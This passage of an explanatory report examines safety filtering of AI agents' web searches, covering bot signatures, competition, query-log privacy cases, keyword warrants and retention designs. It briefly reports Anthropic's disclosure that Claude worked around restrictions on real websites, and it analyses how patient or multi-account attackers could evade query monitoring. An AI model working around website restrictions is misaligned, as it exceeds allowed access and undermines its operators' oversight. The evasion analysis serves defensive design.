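A safety filter would have the same weakness. Suppose a search provider refuses an agent's query about vulnerable servers, and another company sells a way to get the results anyway. On this judge's reasoning, the provider could not use Section 1201 against that company over ordinary links and extracts. It would need another legal basis, and the SerpApi rulings don't settle whether one exists.

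### Proving who runs an agent

Scrapers can pose as people because a website has little reliable information about who is visiting. Any program can send any name in its User-Agent line. A method called Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a cryptographic signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed web address.
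2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request it sends.
3. The website fetches the directory and uses the public key to check the signature.

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AI Search External* gives the address of such a directory for one of Cloudflare's bots. A program without the private key can copy that bot's name but can't produce its signature.

But anyone can create a pair of keys, including an attacker. A valid signature proves that a request came from whoever controls the key, but someone still has to find out who that is and decide whether to trust them. Cloudflare distinguishes bots that their operator controls directly from "intermediary" bots, which end users can control. A signature on a chatbot's search identifies the company that runs the chatbot, not the user who asked the question.

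On a search API, signatures would add fairly little, because the provider already has a key for each account. They would help more on ordinary search pages, which need no key. They could also make it harder for a banned operator to move to another provider, if several providers required the same verified identity. That would require an agreement among competitors and a way to stop banned operators from registering under new names.

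Signatures could also help a provider decide which accounts to filter. The invented provider in the previous section had 99,990 harmless accounts and ten malicious ones. Suppose 90% of the harmless accounts sign their queries and none of the malicious ones do. The provider then needs to filter only the 10,009 unsigned accounts, which include all ten malicious ones. The filter's precision rises from 0.9% to about 8%, because far fewer harmless queries pass through it. But more than 99.9% of the unsigned accounts are still harmless, and the gain disappears once attackers start signing.

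Cloudflare's search service for agents lets customers choose between Ceramic.ai, Exa and Linkup, all of which have committed to Cloudflare's standards for verified bots, according to *Introducing Web Search API* (2026), which Cloudflare published on 2 October. According to *Cloudflare gives agents web search through AI Gateway, with verified crawlers only* (2026), the verification requirement applies to the crawlers that collect pages for these companies. The crawlers must identify themselves and respect websites' preferences, and every search response must link to the pages it used.

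None of this checks the agent that sends the query. An agent looking for a way to make a poison could buy results from a supplier whose crawler follows every rule. The three suppliers also offer "zero data retention" through Cloudflare, and a supplier that keeps no queries can't count an account's flags over a day. The searches still appear in the customer's gateway logs at Cloudflare, so any monitoring over time would probably have to happen there.

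Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* sets out three principles for bots: they should be open about who they are and what they are for, respect site owners' choices and act in good faith. A website can use a signature to check who runs a bot, but not whether the bot's stated purpose is true, and it can judge good faith only from what the bot does.

Even a well-known operator may not be able to vouch for everything its agent will do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed in October that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Those websites could have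 used a signature to identify whose agent was visiting, but not to predict that it would work around a restriction.

Identification is still useful after something has gone wrong, because a website's owner can contact the agent's operator, and a search provider can send the operator a warning that a person might read.

### Would safety checks protect the biggest companies?

Critics could object that safety checks would strengthen the few companies that own large search indexes. Google and Microsoft can afford classifiers, reviewers and identity checks more easily than a small search company can. These large companies could also cite safety when they deny a rival access for commercial reasons.

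Rivals already suspect such motives. Brian Brown, Brave's chief operating officer, told Wired that the Bing closure looked like a tougher line against competitors and a shift towards large customers. SerpApi says Google is trying to limit competition from AI and web services. Both companies profit from open access, so they are not neutral. But SerpApi's customers pay roughly two to five times Google's price per search, apparently because Google won't sell them the volume they need.

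Verification can also create new gatekeepers. A small search company that wants to sell through Cloudflare must follow Cloudflare's rules for crawlers, and The Next Web points out that Cloudflare also sells the tools that websites use to block crawlers. Cloudflare has called on Britain's competition authority to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a website could block one without blocking the other.

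Defenders of safety checks can reply that the concentration came before the checks. Microsoft closed its APIs and Google restricted its own though no safety rule required it, and banning safety checks would not reopen either service. Some checks are also cheap for small companies. A list of known illegal pages, like the Internet Watch Foundation's, works the same way in a small index as in a large one. Reviewing suspicious accounts takes less time when there are fewer customers. In the earlier example, a provider with 1,000 accounts instead of 100,000 would have about ten to review each day, which would take less than two hours. A good classifier costs about the same to build for a provider of any size, but companies could share one.

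Rules could also limit abuse by requiring an index owner to publish its safety grounds for refusing customers, apply them equally to its own AI products, and let refused customers appeal to someone outside the company. Google could still refuse SerpApi to protect its revenue, but it would have to give that as the reason.

This reply addresses the complaint about unfair treatment better than the deeper conflict between competition and control. If three companies own nearly all the useful indexes, an agreement among them covers most agents, but if competition produces ten more companies, a malicious operator needs only one that hasn't joined. The conflict is mildest for shared lists of illegal pages, which a new company can adopt on its first day, and worst for account bans, which depend on the index owner's judgement of a customer who may also be a competitor.

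## Query logs, privacy and the police

A search provider can't decide which accounts to throttle or ban without keeping a record of their queries, or at least of the flags those queries raised. It may need that record for only a day, but while the record exists, an employee can publish it, a thief can copy it, and a court can order the provider to hand it over.

### What AOL published in 2006

In 2006, the internet company AOL put three months of its users' searches on a website for researchers. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), the file held 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts, or about 32 per account. AOL had replaced each account's name with a number. Shostack's *AOL search records 'research'* lists the other fields as the text and time of the query and, if the user clicked on a result, its rank and the site it led to.

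All of an account's searches carried the same number, so anyone could read them together. User 4417749 had made hundreds of searches, on subjects from "numb fingers" to "60 single men". The blog TeachPrivacy quotes the New York Times on how the searches revealed who this person was. The user had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The newspaper traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, who lived in Lilburn.

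She could be identified because a number linked those searches, none of which would have identified her on its own. A provider that adds up an account's flags needs a similar link. Some queries are revealing even without one. Shostack found 260 records that matched the format of an American Social Security number, though some may have been other nine-digit numbers.

### The Justice Department's demand for Google's queries

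A few months earlier, the US Justice Department had sought queries from Google to help defend a law meant to keep sexual material on the web away from children, rather than to investigate a crime. It wanted to test how well filtering software worked, so it demanded the text of every query people had entered in June and July 2005, without any details of who had sent them. AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft appear to have complied with similar demands, but Google refused. The government then cut its request to one week of queries, and finally to 5,000.

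Judge James Ware worried at the hearing that users would think the government was watching what they did on the web (JURIST, *Federal judge disinclined to grant DOJ access to Google search terms*, 2006). Three days later, he ordered Google to supply 50,000 web addresses from its index but no queries (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Gonzales v. Google*, 2006). Wong (2006), one of Google's lawyers, called this "a clear victory for our users".

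Google's victory was narrow. Ware found that the government could build its test from the web addresses alone, so the queries would add too little to justify the loss of users' trust in Google. He didn't rule that queries are private, and a government with a better reason for wanting them might have got them.

The government had argued that the text of a query doesn't identify anyone if no name is attached to it. Ware doubted this because people search for their own names along with other details. He gave the example of a query that combined a name with a search for a late abortion in San Jose. AOL's release of search logs that August showed that the text of queries can identify people.

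He also asked what officials would do if they found a query such as "bomb placement white house" in data they had obtained only to test filters. A department spokesman had told Newsweek that he assumed they would pass anything alarming to the proper authorities. A search provider that keeps queries to catch attackers likewise can't promise that nobody will use them for anything else.

### Keyword warrants

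A keyword warrant makes a search provider identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase, whereas police normally get a warrant for the records of someone they already suspect. Fortune (2026) reports that police used keyword warrants after a series of bombings in Texas and the assassination of a Brazilian politician.

In August 2020, a house fire in Denver killed five people, and police suspected arson. More than two months later they had no suspects, so they asked Google who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. *People v. Seymour* (Hood, 2023) describes three warrants. In the first, police demanded names, birth dates and phone numbers. Google refused because its policy was to supply an anonymised list first. In the second, police demanded two days of location data for each account, and Google refused again. In the third, they asked for IP addresses and device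 codes, and Google sent a list of 61 searches from eight accounts.

Five of the accounts had Colorado addresses, and police used another warrant to get the names behind them. They ruled out two people, one of them a relative of the victims. Prosecutors charged Gavin Seymour and two others with murder.

The Colorado Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it settled little about such warrants. The majority held that the state constitution protects a person's search history even when it is linked only to an IP address, because searches can reveal someone's religion or illness. It assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because police had no particular grounds to suspect each person it covered.

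Police in Pennsylvania investigating a rape in 2016 made Google identify anyone who had searched for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. Google found 14 IP addresses. One led police to John Kurtz, whom they had not suspected, and his DNA matched the sample from the crime. In December 2025 a divided state Supreme Court upheld his conviction.

In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the seven justices reached no majority on whether searches are private, the law professor Orin Kerr explains in *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Three held that searches aren't private, because people choose to type words into a search engine and could visit a library instead. Three others decided only that the police had sufficient grounds for the warrant. Justice Donohue dissented, writing that people need a search engine to take part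 in modern society and that their stored searches amount to "a virtual current biography of the user".

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided a related question in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which police use to ask a company whose phones were near a certain place. The court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the location history that Google stores for them, so police need a valid warrant to get it. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the majority left lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid. Two of the five justices who joined the main opinion already thought the warrant's later stages were not specific enough, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*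 (2026).

The ruling did not cover search terms, but its reasoning may help people whose searches police have obtained. The court compared location history to a personal journal, which remains the user's own even when stored on Google's computers. The comparison may also suit a saved Google search history, where people can review their searches and delete some of them, but it fits a search API's log less well because the person behind an agent can't read that log. The court also stressed that smartphones are indispensable. TeachPrivacy finds this argument weak because the telephones and bank accounts in older cases were indispensable too, and those cases gave people no such protection.

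Google is still contesting these warrants. Aldrete reported in October that it was fighting one in a homicide case (*Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"*, 2026).

How many innocent people a keyword warrant exposes depends mainly on how rare the phrase is. Few people search for an ordinary house, so the Denver list was short. In 2023, the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' headquarters in Washington, where someone had planted pipe bombs in January 2021. Google fought the demand in secret. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) reports Google's argument that complying would put innocent people under scrutiny for politically oriented searches.

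Many people have ordinary reasons to search for the name of a poison, as they do for the name of a party headquarters, but few have reason to search for a particular Denver street address. Police using a keyword warrant also know the date and place of a crime, which lets them discard most searches. A provider looking for harmful patterns in advance has no date or place to narrow the results.

American constitutional limits on searches restrict the government, and they apply to a private company only when it acts for the government, as Fisher Phillips' *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Holds No Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Internet Search* explains in its advice to employers. A search provider could therefore scan its own logs without a warrant. If the government ordered it to scan them and report suspects, a defendant could argue that the provider was working for the police. A voluntary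 scheme so faces fewer legal obstacles, but it gives the people whose searches are scanned less protection.

### When an agent writes the query

People who type into a search box choose every word the provider receives, but an agent writes the query for its user and can add details it has remembered. Suppose a man told a chatbot that he takes lithium for bipolar disorder, and weeks later asks what he can take for a sore back. The agent might search for "painkillers safe with lithium bipolar". He typed none of those words that day, and he may not know that a search took place. The three Pennsylvania justices relied on the user's choice to type the terms and press Enter, so their reasoning applies poorly to him, though a prosecutor could answer that he chose to use the chatbot.

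The chatbot company's API key gives him some protection. The search provider records the company's account, so his queries are mixed with those of thousands of strangers, and no ID number links them to each other. Someone with the log could still link some of them by timing and similarity of meaning, much as Ning and colleagues did to rebuild sessions. Police could also go from the search provider to the chatbot company, which may have his name and the whole conversation.

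A chatbot's user can do little about any of this. He may not know which search provider received the query, and if he was using a chatbot on a shop's website, he may not know who runs the chatbot either. Judges in Colorado and Pennsylvania both relied on Google's terms of service but reached opposite conclusions. Kerr thinks such terms shouldn't change anyone's constitutional rights. The user of a chatbot usually hasn't accepted any terms from the search provider, so neither court's argument easily applies to him.

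A search provider could ask chatbot companies to attach a number for each user, so that it could throttle one person instead of everyone who shares the company's API key. But a permanent number beside every query exposed AOL's users, so a number that changed every day would be safer. AOL's average account made about one search every three days, so with daily numbers, many searches would probably not have been linked to any others.

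### How long providers keep queries

Search engines differ widely in how long they keep user data, and search APIs differ just as much. Google keeps the searches of signed-in users for 18 months by default, according to Donohue's dissent. Internet News' *AOL Leaked Search Queries* reports that the search engine Ixquick deleted IP addresses within 48 hours in 2006.

| Service | What the provider keeps or receives | Could it count one account's flags for a day? | For 30 days? |
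|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search, signed-in users | Searches and identity, 18 months by default | Yes | Yes |
| Brave's search API | Queries, for up to 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| Ixquick in 2006 | IP addresses, for less than 48 hours | Yes, by address | No |
| Bing, for ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu workspaces | Queries with no user, account or device identifiers | Not for one workspace | Not for one workspace |
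| Ceramic.ai, Exa and Linkup, on zero-retention terms through Cloudflare | No queries | Only if the terms allow a bare count | Only if the terms allow a bare count |

Zero retention suits a hospital or a law firm because a supplier can't leak or hand over queries it has already deleted, but it can also leave a crime unsolved. Denver police went to Google more than two months after the fire, and a company that deleted queries after 30 days would have had no relevant ones to give them.

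Under zero retention, a provider could still filter each query as it arrives, refuse it if necessary, and then delete the text. But it couldn't combine evidence from several queries, and a single flag is weak evidence, as the invented provider's low precision showed.

### Keeping less

A provider can add up evidence without keeping a full log, most simply by deleting everything after a day. The invented provider acted on any account with ten flags, which caught attackers who sent 100 harmful queries a day. Suppose a patient attacker instead sends 1,000 queries a day, only three of them harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so the account gets about 3.7 flags a day. The table again assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent.

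| | Daily count, limit of 10 flags | 30-day count, limit of 60 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Average flags, harmless account | 1 | 30 |
| Average flags, patient attacker | 3.7 | 111 |
| Chance of catching the attacker within 30 days | About 0.2% | Almost certain |
| Harmless accounts wrongly caught | One every three months | About one a year |

A short window therefore makes patient attackers much harder to detect but has little effect on detecting those in a hurry. For the same reason, a user number that changed daily would let a patient attacker hide among the other users of a chatbot company's key. Counting over a longer period also has the problem described earlier, that harmless queries from security firms and laboratories keep triggering the filter.

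The provider can keep the 30-day count without storing the text of queries. It can add one to an account's total whenever the filter flags a query, then delete the query. Police with a keyword warrant would get nothing from these totals. But the provider could no longer search past queries for a newly discovered attack, as SearchAudit did with Bing's logs. It also couldn't compare the wording of queries from different accounts, so an attacker who used 100 accounts would be harder to detect. And a customer who complained about being throttled would have no way to show that the flagged queries were harmless.

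Storing a hash of each query, a code computed from its text, would protect people less than it seems to. The Denver police warrant covered nine spellings of one address, and a provider could still comply by hashing all nine and looking for matches.

Another compromise is to keep only the flagged queries. The invented provider would then keep about 101,000 queries a day instead of 100 million, including 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A reviewer could read them and a customer could contest them, though neither would see the unflagged searches that might explain them. The smaller file is also more dangerous in one respect, because it is in effect a list of suspects. Police who obtained it might take a flag as a sign of guilt, even though about 99% of the entries are harmless.

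Checks run by the customer would keep queries away from the search provider's reviewers. The provider would supply a filter for the chatbot company to run on its own computers, and would learn only how many cases the company had dealt with. The chatbot company can also read the whole conversation, so it should make fewer mistakes. But a malicious operator would leave the filter off, and could use a copy of it to test different wordings in private until one passed. Customer-run checks might therefore catch a chatbot's harmful users but miss every attacker who runs their own agent, the group that search providers are most needed to stop.

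The last of these designs requires a person to review a case before the provider reports it to anyone. Without review, the hypothetical provider could report about 995 harmless accounts in a day along with the ten malicious ones. Review would spare most of the 995, but it takes time, and an attacker can send 100 queries in minutes. The provider can slow the account immediately, since slowing a harmless account is easy to undo, and wait for the review before reporting anyone.

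The reviewer needs text to read, so this safeguard works with bare counts only if the operator supplies the text. In its replies to the Denver police, Google first sent a list without names and identified people only after a further warrant. A search provider could likewise begin by telling the chatbot company that certain queries looked dangerous, and let the company check the conversation. This would fail if the chatbot company was itself the attacker, because the company would then know to move to another provider.

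### Do people search less when they feel watched?

Google told Ware in 2006 that even the appearance of giving in to the government would put some people off searching. He accepted that this could hurt the company, although Google hadn't measured the effect.

Later studies of searches for child abuse material show that some people are deterred. The fall that Steel found in Google searches began in July 2013, months before Google added its filters and warnings. It followed David Cameron's speech about catching offenders and came a month after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance. Google's sterner warning of 2025 also deterred some people from searching again.

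These people were mostly looking for something illegal, so the drop in searches was welcome. The worry is that monitoring AI agents would reduce lawful searches too. Steel's data are somewhat reassuring, since searches for adult pornography stayed level while the others dropped. But people can easily tell that adult pornography is lawful, whereas a chemistry student can't tell which questions about nerve agents a filter will flag and may decide not to ask any.

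Monitoring can also lead people to tell their agents less. If the man with the sore back learned that police could obtain a log of his chatbot's searches, he might not mention that he takes lithium. The chatbot could then recommend a painkiller that is dangerous to take with it.

### The comparison with fraud

Search providers can reply that they already log queries to prevent fraud and abuse, so a safety check adds little to what a thief or a court could obtain. This is reasonable for Brave, which keeps its log for 90 days, but not for a supplier that has promised zero retention and would have to start storing some data.

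Preventing fraud takes less information than a safety check. To find a stolen card or a customer who is evading a rate limit, a provider needs payment details and the number and timing of queries, and it can usually ignore what the queries are about. A safety check adds a judgement about what the customer is trying to do. The provider could store that judgement separately, delete it sooner and promise to use it only for throttling, but a court could still order it to hand over the record.
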